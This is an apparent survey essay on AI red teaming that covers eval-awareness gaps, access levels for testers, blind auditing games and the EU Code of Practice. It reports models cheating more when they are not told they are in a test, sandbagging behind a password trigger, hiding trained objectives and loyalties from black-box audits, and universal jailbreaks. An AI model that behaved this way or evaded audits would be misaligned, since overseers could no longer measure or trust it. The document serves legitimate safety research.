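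In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared safety tests with decisions that agents had made in real use, which they could do because they work at OpenAI. In each test, an agent working on a long task came across something like a warning or a restriction and had to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations, whereas Volkswagen's cars did better in tests. Some of the largest gaps were in models that often stated a wrong idea of what the test was measuring.

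Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the agents. Saying only that this was a test made no significant difference, but stating the test's objective had a substantial effect, and a correct objective shifted performance in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. This makes sense if, for example, an agent assumes that a test measures persistence and pushes past a warning it should have obeyed.

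A small experiment on a newer model appears to contradict the first of these results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

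The author calls the work very tentative, done in a couple of days, and chose the added sentence because it seemed the most telling change to try. The two findings may also be compatible. The added sentence identified the setting as a test and hinted at the objective, since it stated that someone was measuring the model's behaviour.

Anthropic has looked for the same effect inside its models. An investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews the record of a test, and a judge model scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of the test shaped a choice. A score of six or more means the readings connect that awareness to something the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed an effect by this measure, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. The post criticizes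 Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell whether the tests make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Testers also cannot rely on a model to mention when it has recognised a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that explicit remarks about testing were extremely rare in its experiments, but judged that models were probably sometimes aware of being tested without mentioning it. *Model Organism* has since reported a model deliberately trained so that it can infer from a prompt that it is in a test without mentioning this in its written reasoning.

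In the Volkswagen case, researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Hsu and Arnesen made a similar comparison for AI, and OpenAI has started to track the gap between behaviour in tests and in real use. In bank tests, testers also attack the live system without telling its defenders. AI red teams could do this with a deployed product, but before release there is no real use to compare with, and a suspicious prompt may reveal the test however well the testers keep the secret.

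### The argument for a single discipline

Sinha and colleagues accept that AI has distinctive properties, yet they argue that AI red teaming should be a specialised form of cyber red teaming. Their argument has the following steps:

1. The defining feature of red teaming is that it imitates an adversary.
2. Most AI systems consist of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software.
3. Attackers take the weakest route into a system, whether or not it goes through the model.
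4. A team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, therefore fails to imitate an attacker.
5. Security has mature methods and institutions, and extending them to AI would be easier, faster and cheaper than starting again.
6. AI red teaming should therefore develop as part of cyber red teaming.

The second and third steps are strong. A chatbot has a login page, a database and connections to other services, and a thief who wants customer records may attack those instead of prompting the model. Parts that are safe on their own can become unsafe in combination, though engineers can also build a secure system from insecure parts with the right controls.

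For the fifth step, Sinha and colleagues cite written rules for engagements, procedures for reporting flaws, and well-maintained collections of tools such as Metasploit. They also note that cyber red teaming has adapted to the internet, cloud computing and everyday devices with network connections. They think that AI is the next such change and that security teams need AI specialists, who need security methods just as much.

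#### The evidence from published papers

The earlier comparison of 99 AI papers and 69 security papers comes from *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, a 2025 review published by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and written by several of the same researchers. They recorded which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned.

None of the AI papers reported planning with the client, scanning the target, analysing it for vulnerabilities or exploiting a flaw in conventional software. All of them reported exploiting an AI component, which none of the security papers did. The security papers covered more stages overall.

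Adversa AI's summary of the review, *What Can Generative AI Red Teaming Learn from Cyber Red Teaming*, gives further figures. It reports that 93 of the 99 AI papers dealt only with direct prompt attacks, 1% examined training data and 5% examined the databases that models draw on. Eight papers reported disclosing their findings to the people responsible. These figures are best treated as rough, because Adversa sells AI security services and its summary also puts the share of jailbreaking attacks at 85%, which does not match 93 out of 99.

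The comparison shows two research literatures with almost no overlap, which is unsurprising since papers about AI red teaming attack AI. It is weaker evidence about working red teams, because a paper may leave out the planning to focus on the attack that interests its readers, and company teams publish little of what they do. At least one company team already covers both kinds of target. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported that Microsoft's AI red team found an outdated software component in a video application.

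Even with perfect evidence, the first four steps would establish only that someone should test the whole system. Two separate professions could do that together, as architects and structural engineers do when they work on the same building. The case for a single discipline depends on the fifth step, which is a judgement about cost and convenience.

### The case for separate institutions

The fifth step is also the one that supporters of a separate discipline dispute. Sinha and colleagues fairly describe these supporters as holding that software and AI are different in kind, so each needs a red team that concentrates on its own problems. Some want new centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws, and separate reward schemes for the people who find them. They fear that security would impose the wrong structure on a fast-changing field. Practitioners on an industry panel took a similar view of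 the work itself, and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Red Teaming Insights from the Front Lines of GenAI Security* concludes that AI red teaming "differs fundamentally from traditional security practices".

Sinha and colleagues reply that AI and conventional systems have the same kinds of vulnerabilities, even if the systems themselves differ in kind, because an attacker follows the easiest path. This is a good argument against testing models in isolation. It doesn't settle who should receive reports of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, since an office set up to handle software bugs may have nobody who can assess them.

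Spring and Bawa provide some evidence that existing institutions can adapt. CISA has already received requests to run penetration tests on language models, and it includes AI systems in its security assessments. Spring and Bawa concede that AI needs some different tools and techniques, but see no need for a drastically different approach. Their confidence is unsurprising, since they are defending their own agency's role. In Britain, AISI has worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on how far security's disclosure methods can apply to AI safeguards, which suggests adapting existing methods rather than merging the two fields completely or starting afresh.

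People disagree partly because they have different activities in mind. CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* notes that some experts consider prompt attacks closer to stress testing, which pushes software to its limits, than to cyber red teaming. If they are right, trying thousands of prompts on a bare model could reasonably become its own speciality. But testing an assistant that can read company email belongs with security, because the easiest attack may involve the mailbox, the password or the model.

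### Red teaming as a social task

Other critics question the first step, that red teaming is essentially the imitation of an adversary. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, describe it as a broader exercise in critical thinking. They trace the colour in its name to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy and blue for Prussian forces. They also recall that Israeli intelligence, after failing to foresee the 1973 Yom Kippur War, set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. The unit argued against its own side's analysis, which does not require breaking into a system.

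Majumdar and colleagues propose red teaming at two levels. At the lower level, a red team tests the model, and at the upper level it examines the whole system through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI and what the system must never do. During design, it would ask how users might come to rely on the system too much. Lawyers, managers and policy specialists would take part as well as engineers.

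They agree with Sinha and colleagues that AI testers should adopt security's experience and look beyond the model, but disagree with them about what red teaming is for. The broader version could prevent a bad product, while an attack on the finished system would only expose it. But the broader version's results are harder to check, because testers can't prove that a company was wrong to build something by capturing a flag. A firm could also call almost any planning meeting a red-team exercise.

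Gillespie and colleagues raise the separate problem of who decides what the red team should look for. Social media companies at first relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge harmful posts, and often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced. AI companies could repeat the mistake if a small internal team decides what counts as harm. Diverse volunteers may notice more, but Gillespie and colleagues warn that asking marginalised people to explain their mistreatment, often without pay, can become exploitative.

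Gillespie and colleagues' second concern is the psychological harm the work may do to testers. A tester may have to spend the day imagining how a harasser or a trafficker thinks, and then read what the model produces. One red teamer proposed the motto "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." The paper compares the risks to those of content moderation, which has left some workers with post-traumatic stress disorder. It also warns of moral injury, the distress people feel after acting against their own moral code. Employees may be unable to refuse the work, and confidentiality agreements may stop them from talking about it. Automation could reduce their exposure, but it could also make the remaining human work easier to overlook.

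Gillespie and colleagues work at Microsoft Research, but they argue largely from the history of content moderation, not from internal information or a study of red teams. They acknowledge that little research exists on the psychological effects of red teaming. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) add some direct evidence in *Organization Matters*. They interviewed 15 red teamers from various organisations and identified organisational problems that made the work less effective, including the marginalisation of vulnerable red teamers.

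Sinha and colleagues have a partial reply. They include social and psychological harms among the risks of AI, and advise security teams to consult specialists such as psychologists and sociologists when an engagement covers such harms. They also advise teams to limit testers' exposure to disturbing material and offer recovery services. These measures would add missing expertise and protect testers, but the red team and the organisation that hires it would still agree the scope without input from the people the system might harm.

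## What the testers know about the target

After agreeing on a scope with the red team, the client has to decide how much to tell the testers. People often confuse this with how much the imagined attacker knows. A company worried about a stranger who has only a chat window may still give its testers the source code of the filter behind it. The exercise still represents that stranger as long as the testers attack through the chat window.

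The testers' knowledge also affects how to interpret a result. It is reassuring when well-informed testers fail, but if they succeed, an outsider might never have found the same route. A success by testers with no inside information is alarming because any capable outsider could repeat it, while a failure may only mean that they looked in the wrong places.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

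In a black-box test of a company network, the testers may start with little more than the company's name and have to find its servers, staff and suppliers themselves. In a grey-box test, they might get a rough diagram of the network and an ordinary employee's account. White-box testers get full information, including source code, settings and administrators' documentation. These categories cover access as well as knowledge, since testers can also use an employee's account to attack the network.

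*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the same three terms for AI by how much testers can see beyond a model's outputs. Black-box testers write inputs and read the replies. Grey-box testers see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box testers see all of them and can also retrain the model. The paper adds outside-the-box access, which covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

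| Item | What it is | What it offers testers |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training has adjusted | A copy to run, inspect and alter |
| Activations | The numbers the model computes while it processes an input | Signs of what the model represents internally |
| Gradients | A measure of how small changes would affect a chosen result | A directed search for failures |
| Raw output scores (logits) | A score for each possible next word | The probability of a rare reply |
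| Reasoning text | What the model writes before its final answer | Help in telling a refusal from an inability |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to the model | The source of some refusals |
| Training data | The material from which the model learned | Clues to abilities, biases and planted examples |
| Version without safeguards | The model without its training to refuse, often called "helpful-only" | A better measure of what the model can do |

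Gradients make a search much faster. Suppose L(x) measures how close the model's response to an input x comes to the failure that testers are looking for. The gradient

∇L(x) = (∂L/∂x₁, ∂L/∂x₂, …, ∂L/∂xₙ)

gives the effect on L of a tiny change in each part of the input. With an image, testers can use it to adjust every pixel at once in the most damaging direction. Text is harder because a word cannot change by a tiny amount, though researchers have found approximations.

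The raw output scores save effort in a different way. If zᵢ is the score for word i, the model's probability of choosing that word next is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Testers who can't see the probabilities a model assigns to each word have to run a prompt many times and count how often a reply appears. If a model gives a particular forbidden reply once in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Testers who can see the probabilities can calculate the chance of that exact reply by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, but they have to think of the reply first.

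Specialists define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts a helpful-only version, the reasoning text and a switch for the filters as black-box access, because testers still see only text going in and coming out. It classes retraining on the testers' own data as grey-box, whereas Casper and colleagues reserve retraining for white-box access and a close substitute. A report that mentions only "black-box testing" could therefore describe tests of either the product as customers see it or a model with every safeguard off, so readers need a list of what the testers had.

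### The case for telling testers more

The most practical reason to give testers information about the target is to save time. A determined attacker can spend months learning how a company works, while its testers may have only weeks. A network diagram at the start, or more information when they get stuck, leaves them more time for attacks. A model has far too many possible inputs to cover, so black-box testers have to guess which ones are worth trying. Casper and colleagues consider such tests unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

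Secrets also leak when employees change jobs, contractors lose laptops, or customers work out how a filter behaves by trying it. An owner who tests only against uninformed attackers is relying on that information staying private for as long as the system is in use.

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knew everything about it except the key. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers. Secrecy may slow an attacker down, but a defence should not depend on it. Testers who know the design can check whether the defence would hold against an attacker who also knows it.

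The principle fits models imperfectly, because a developer cannot recall a stolen model the way the users of a cipher can replace a leaked key in minutes. Whoever has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, and Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety training. A red team that assumed an attacker with full control of the weights would therefore defeat most current models and learn little from it. For a company that keeps its weights private, it makes more sense to assume that the attacker knows the system prompt and the filter's rules, and to protect the weights as one would protect a key. If anyone can download the weights, it is accurate to assume that the attacker has full knowledge of the model.

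Inside access also helps testers explain a result. When a filter blocks a harmful request, black-box testers may not learn whether the model would have refused it. If it would not have, the system depends on the filter alone to stop such requests. Testers who can examine the model and the filter separately can tell the developer which one to repair.

Casper and colleagues also argue that access to a model's activations can provide stronger evidence that a problem is absent than a set of harmless replies can. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adapts its answers to a user's politics. Queries alone let the auditor collect examples in which it does or doesn't, but with access to the activations, the auditor can also train a classifier to detect from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't carry the information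 it would need to flatter either side. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

### Objections to wider access

Inside information can produce unrealistic findings. A tester who has read the source code may report a flaw that no outsider would have found in ten years. If engineers spend a month repairing it, they have less time to fix the flaws that criminals are using.

Apruzzese and colleagues, a group from industry and universities, put the objection to machine learning researchers in a paper titled "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients". According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify an attacker who had computed gradients to build a real-world attack. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to programs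 that watch a network for intruders. An outsider has no access to such a program's gradients and normally can't query it. Network traffic also has to follow strict rules, which limits how an attacker can disguise it. On this view, the practical threat comes from simple changes that an attacker makes to traffic without using gradients or queries.

This is a good reason to doubt that gradient attacks on intrusion detectors are common. It is weaker evidence about chatbots, since anyone can query them. Attackers also seldom publish how they developed their methods, and they may not need gradients to exploit the same weakness. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers the objection and suggests that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one, instead of calculating which change to make as a researcher would, so the gradient would mainly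 save effort.

An attacker can also compute gradients on a different model. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from researchers who developed them on a freely available model and then tried them on the commercial ones. Those researchers started with no more access to the commercial models than a customer has. A red team can deal with much of the realism problem by using inside knowledge to find a weakness, then repeating the attack through the ordinary interface before reporting that a customer could do it.

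*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum any audit needs. It lets auditors use the same approach on any kind of model and observe the system's behaviour directly, which a developer's documents may describe wrongly. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that guarantee is less secure when a model can recognise a test. The paper leaves open when auditors need deeper access, so it is compatible with much of what Casper and colleagues recommend.

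The security risks are harder to dismiss. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who see word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. Evaluators who test a filter thoroughly end up with a list of weaknesses that would be useful to an attacker. Someone who works for several developers may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Protecting against these risks takes staff time, and the employees who know how to do it may already be busy.

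Casper and colleagues think developers can reduce these risks to about the level they already accept from ordinary business. They propose three kinds of protection:

- **Technical:** testers send their analyses to the developer's servers and get results back, but cannot copy the weights. They might first develop an analysis on a mock model and then submit it to run on the real one.
- **Physical:** testers work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities.
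- **Legal:** contracts and professional rules restrict what testers may disclose, as they do for financial auditors.

The paper also points out that developers regularly hire from one another, so employees may spread more secrets than auditors do. But it concedes that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both secure and flexible enough for a thorough audit. Even harmless-looking numbers may let someone reconstruct part of a model.

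### What blind audits have found

Researchers have tested the value of access with auditing games, in which one team hides a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. The first team knows what it hid, so the researchers can score the second team's findings.

#### The hidden-objective audit

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported a blind audit of a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit errors in the kind of automated scoring that developers use in training. Four teams investigated it without knowing this. The three teams with the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that direct questioning never revealed the objective under realistic conditions.

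The result supports wider access, but only one team went without it, and that team might have failed for other reasons. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data. The model had learned its objective partly from documents describing the behaviour, so searching the training data could bring a team very close to the answer. The audit therefore can't show how well those teams would have done with the weights alone.

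#### A larger comparison of tools

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 56 models. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation, and had been given extra training not to confess it. The auditor was also a model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

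With ordinary chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, a black-box one in which a second model wrote many varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that used the target's internals did worse. One that altered the activations to make the target more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

Results depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. White-box tools raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. The tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. This supports the suspicion that Marks and colleagues' model was an unusually easy target for auditors with inside access.

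Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced useful evidence that the auditor failed to use. It sometimes neglected the tool, mistook noise for a signal or could not turn a clue into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same internals. The black-box tools also gave the auditor more access than the name implies, because some bypassed the normal chat format, which most customers cannot do.

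#### Varying what auditors know

Lamerton and Roger varied how much the testers knew about the target while keeping their tools the same. They trained models of three sizes to secretly favour a particular politician in certain conversations and otherwise behave normally. They applied five fixed black-box methods, with 30 replies for each combination of model, method and level of knowledge.

Auditors detected nothing when they knew only that a model might have a hidden objective, when they knew that it might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew what would trigger that loyalty. When they knew the name of the politician involved but not the trigger, the best result was 17%, or five replies out of 30. The kind of information therefore mattered more than the amount.

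An automated auditor that had both the name and the trigger drew out the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the trained models. But it also drew out similar behaviour in 70% of its conversations with the smallest untrained model. An auditor that knows exactly what to look for can lead a model into behaviour it wasn't trained to show, so a test like this needs a comparison with untrained models.

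The training data was much more revealing. A model that rated samples of the data for suspicious content could pick out the planted examples even when they made up about 3% of the total, although it raised more false alarms as they became rarer. No amount of questioning made up for not having the data. The data would be useless, however, if a dishonest developer edited it before handing it over.

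#### The underperformance game

AISI ran a harder game with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes an attempt to detect sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its real ability. A model that sandbagged could appear too weak to be dangerous and so be released with too few safeguards.

A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did badly on some tests unless the input contained a secret password. The password let the researchers confirm that these models still had the ability. The other three were honest, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to arouse suspicion. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. In the first phase it could question the models and read their activations, but could not retrain them or use gradients. In the second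 phase it could retrain them on up to 16 correct examples.

| Model | Truth | Blue team's suspicion, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while coin flips would average two and a half. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model safe to deploy. But the red team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like real mistakes.

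Retraining exposed Cedar, because a single correct example restored its full ability. The same method would probably have caught Oak, but the team ran out of time before trying it on the right test. Retraining was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it, because some honest models also improved with an example. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retrain models this way before measuring their abilities, whether or not they suspect sandbagging.

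The blue team struggled partly because it lacked outside-the-box information. The rules barred it from working out which existing models the five came from. Yew was a small model made to look larger with extra layers that did nothing, so it seemed suspiciously weak for its size. One accurate sentence about its origin would probably have removed the suspicion. Real evaluators could ask a developer for this information, but they would have to check the answer if the developer was trying to fool them, which is the case the game was meant to represent.

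The numbers are too small to give a reliable detection rate. There was one blue team, and it played both phases in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from extra time. The red team also built its sandbagging models on purpose. Models that learned to sandbag by accident might be easier to catch, or harder if they actively resisted.

### Tests that alter the model

Retraining a model goes beyond knowing about the target, because the testers change it. Che and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, asked whether making such changes is useful even when real attackers can only send prompts. They tested models whose developers had tried to remove or suppress dangerous knowledge, and compared attacks that change a model's weights or activations with attacks that change only its input.

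The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of input attacks that the researchers had held back. They also found that a few underlying factors accounted for much of the models' resistance to the various attacks. If this holds more widely, testers could alter a model to estimate its weakness to prompts that nobody has invented yet. This would partly answer the complaint about unrealistic findings, since an attack that no customer could carry out would still help to predict attacks that customers could. But a correlation across a set of models does not prove that a user could reach a particular flaw from a chat window.

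*TamperBench* (2026) extends this work with a common set of tampering attacks, defences and measurements. It tests both whether a model still refuses after tampering and what it can still do. Both matter because a model that answers every dangerous question with nonsense has lost its safeguards but is not much use to an attacker. The tests are most directly relevant to models that anyone can download and modify, which, according to the paper, are only several months behind the best closed models.

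### Access under the EU Code of Practice

The EU has written some of these ideas into its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter applies to the most advanced models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

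Appendix 3.4 of the chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), sets out what evaluation teams should receive. Under point 1, their access to the model must be adequate for the evaluation and include, "as appropriate", activations, gradients, logits, reasoning text and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also consider the security risks of deeper access and take suitable precautions.

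Point 2 covers information, including the model's specification and system prompt, relevant training data, test sets and the results of past evaluations. The appropriate information depends on the risk and the evaluation method. Appendix 3.5 extends both points to independent outside evaluators. Signatories must use such evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the signatories have searched properly and found nobody qualified.

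Under Appendix 3.2 of the Code, evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might realistically misuse it. This is a minimum, so developers may give testers far more than an attacker would have.

"As appropriate" can be interpreted in many ways. Charnock and colleagues try to narrow its meaning by matching each of three levels of access to a standard that the Code uses.

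| Level | Access to the model | Examples of added information | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Queries, reasoning text, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | System prompt, topics in the training data, details of safeguards | Best practice |
| 2 | Level 1 plus word probabilities, filter responses and retraining on the testers' data | Tool settings, methods of internal evaluations | State of the art |
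| 3 | Level 2 plus activations, gradients and full access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal reports | More innovative |

On this reading, a developer could withhold gradients and activations and still meet the minimum, even though point 1 names both. The European Commission has not endorsed the levels, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that others could interpret the Code differently. They think leading developers could already achieve the second level. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried full white-box access on a closed model.

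The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight companies, largely from their answers to a survey. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai reported that the deepest access they had given outsiders included a helpful-only or base version of a model. Google DeepMind had given access to Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. None of these four reported sharing gradients or activations. The institute found no mention of outside testing before release for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

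## What the testers and the model under test are able to do

Besides information, testers and attackers need skill, tools, money, staff and a way to reach the target. These means make up the attacker's capability and determine which moves are possible, the set that Biggio and Roli write as Φ. A team that receives a model's gradients but has nobody who can use them is little better off than a customer. AI testers also have to find out what the model itself can do, which is harder than it seems.

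### Attacker profiles

Security teams can't study every possible attacker, so they sort attackers into profiles according to their means. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007), in *Categorizing Threat*, built a set of profiles at Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the US Department of Energy. Intelligence agencies often knew a good deal about dangerous groups but could not share secrets with power companies. With the profiles as a common scale, an agency could warn a company about a level 3 attacker without naming the group.

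| Level | Intensity | Stealth | Time | Technical staff | Computer knowledge | Physical knowledge | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | High | Years to decades | Hundreds | High | High | High |
| 2 | High | High | Years to decades | Tens of tens | Medium | High | Medium |
| 3 | High | High | Months to years | Tens of tens | High | Medium | Medium |
| 4 | Medium | High | Weeks to months | Tens | High | Medium | Medium |
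| 5 | High | Medium | Weeks to months | Tens | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | Medium | Medium | Weeks to months | Ones | Medium | Medium | Low |
| 7 | Medium | Medium | Months to years | Tens | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | Low | Low | Days to weeks | Ones | Low | Low | Low |

Intensity is how much the attackers will risk for their goal. The staff column includes only people who build or use the weapons. "Tens of tens" means several small groups with limited contact between them. Access is the ability to get someone inside a restricted system, for example by placing one of their members there or blackmailing an employee.

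The table has no column for money, because currencies change in value and a sum is hard to translate into ability. Duggan and colleagues treat money as a multiplier that can strengthen other attributes, such as knowledge. Money can also weaken an attribute, since a group that buys outside help is easier to notice.

The scale has been applied to real cases. The 2007 cyberattacks on Estonia would belong at levels 1 to 3 if a single organisation was responsible, which nobody had established. Joseph Konopka, who recruited followers in a chat room to damage power substations, was placed at level 6. People who shot at power-line towers in Oregon were placed at the bottom.

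The levels rest on professional judgement rather than measurements, and the reasoning has gaps. Duggan and colleagues describe the attributes as independent, but say that groups with more technical staff will necessarily have more knowledge. In their table, however, level 7 attackers have more staff than level 6 attackers but less knowledge. They also assume that one person or a few people cannot have a high level of knowledge.

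AI has made that last assumption riskier. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with people on hacking tasks. RAND's earlier study had found no statistically significant benefit to people who used the language models of 2025, and participants almost never completed the harder challenges. The agents available in April 2026 gave many more people hacking abilities, including people without special expertise. A novice who uses such an agent might not rate any higher on Sandia's scale, because its knowledge column excludes expertise from outside the group.

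The safety and security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines one type of attacker more concretely. "Non-state external threats" are roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation, with major infrastructure for cyberattacks already in place but no access to the target organisation. These attackers target the developer, perhaps to steal a model's weights, and are not customers misusing a chatbot. They probably fit level 4 on Sandia's scale best.

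A large developer could afford a red team of this size. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gives the average US penetration tester's salary as about $125,000 a year, so ten testers would cost about $417,000 in wages for four months. The developer would find it much harder to reproduce the attackers' existing infrastructure and their willingness to break the law. Security certification combines several of these factors in a single score, called attack potential, but calculating that score doesn't give a red team access to means it isn't allowed to use.

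### How a red team differs from the attacker it imitates

Four of Sandia's eight threat levels describe high-intensity attackers, who accept prison, and sometimes the deaths of bystanders, in order to succeed. A red team can copy these attackers' technical skill, but it cannot threaten an employee's family or cut the power to a hospital to create a distraction.

Ordinary engagements also limit what testers may do. Lin and colleagues paid ten security professionals to test a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The participants were not allowed to destroy data, cause outages, lock people out of their accounts, send deceptive emails to staff, or test the university's outside suppliers and cloud providers. Even large scans needed care because they could overload services that people depended on.

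Some of these restrictions removed common routes into an organisation. Lin and colleagues list deceptive emails among the methods behind most real breaches, along with stolen passwords and unpatched software. The participants also had about ten hours of active work, whereas most penetration tests last one or two weeks. Each of the ten still found at least one critical flaw that gave them control of a system.

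But the testers had advantages a criminal would lack. Each received an account with a student's permissions. The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The study is therefore good evidence that the network had serious flaws, but we can't infer much from it about whether the defenders would have stopped someone exploiting them.

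A red team may also have rarer skills than the people it stands in for. By late 2025, AISI's specialists had found a universal jailbreak (a single method that works across many harmful requests) in every system they had tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) adds that a novice would probably need far longer to develop an attack like the most demanding of these. A team like AISI's may therefore overestimate what an ordinary customer could do. It better represents a well-funded group that can hire specialists.

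### Why AI red teams need subject experts

A penetration tester who reaches a customer database can usually tell that the attack worked. When a model gives advice about a biological experiment, the tester can see that it answered, but only someone who knows the subject can judge whether the advice would work in a laboratory.

Ahmad and colleagues write that OpenAI chooses outside experts to suit the model. For GPT-4, the company prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might act autonomously or seek power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, experience with misinformation and bias was more relevant. Other projects might need a lawyer, a doctor or someone who understands the politics of a region.

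In the natural sciences, OpenAI suggests that testers ask how much a model changes the risk, such as by making a task faster, cheaper or more accurate, or by reducing the expertise it requires. Testers also look for limitations, since a confident mistake could endanger someone who relies on the model for legitimate work. The scientists who assessed o1, for example, considered laboratory safety.

The EU Code requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk they are studying. A doctorate, a recognised evaluation method or three years of relevant work can indicate that someone is qualified. Different team members can supply the two kinds of knowledge. A microbiologist may not know how to get the best work out of a language model, and an engineer who does may not recognise a useless result.

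Experts are expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that smaller organisations may not be able to run this kind of exercise at scale. Experts with early access can also gain an unfair advantage in their own research or business. More fundamentally, models are overtaking the people who judge them. On AISI's open-ended questions, people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models surpassed the biology experts in 2024, and by 2025 AISI found that models scored up to 60% higher than those experts.

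Experiments are slow, but they can settle some questions that experts can't, because the results don't depend on whether an examiner knows more than the model. AISI asked models to write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) and had other models score them out of ten for feasibility. A score below five meant that something essential was missing. AISI then checked the scoring by trying selected protocols in a real laboratory.

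Sometimes the best test subject is a novice, because experts already know too much to show, by trying a model themselves, how much it helps someone without training. In another AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote protocols with help from either an AI model or the internet alone. The odds of a feasible protocol were 4.7 times higher in the AI group, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 7.9. If one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, for instance, this would mean that just over half of the AI group did.

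### Drawing out what a model can do

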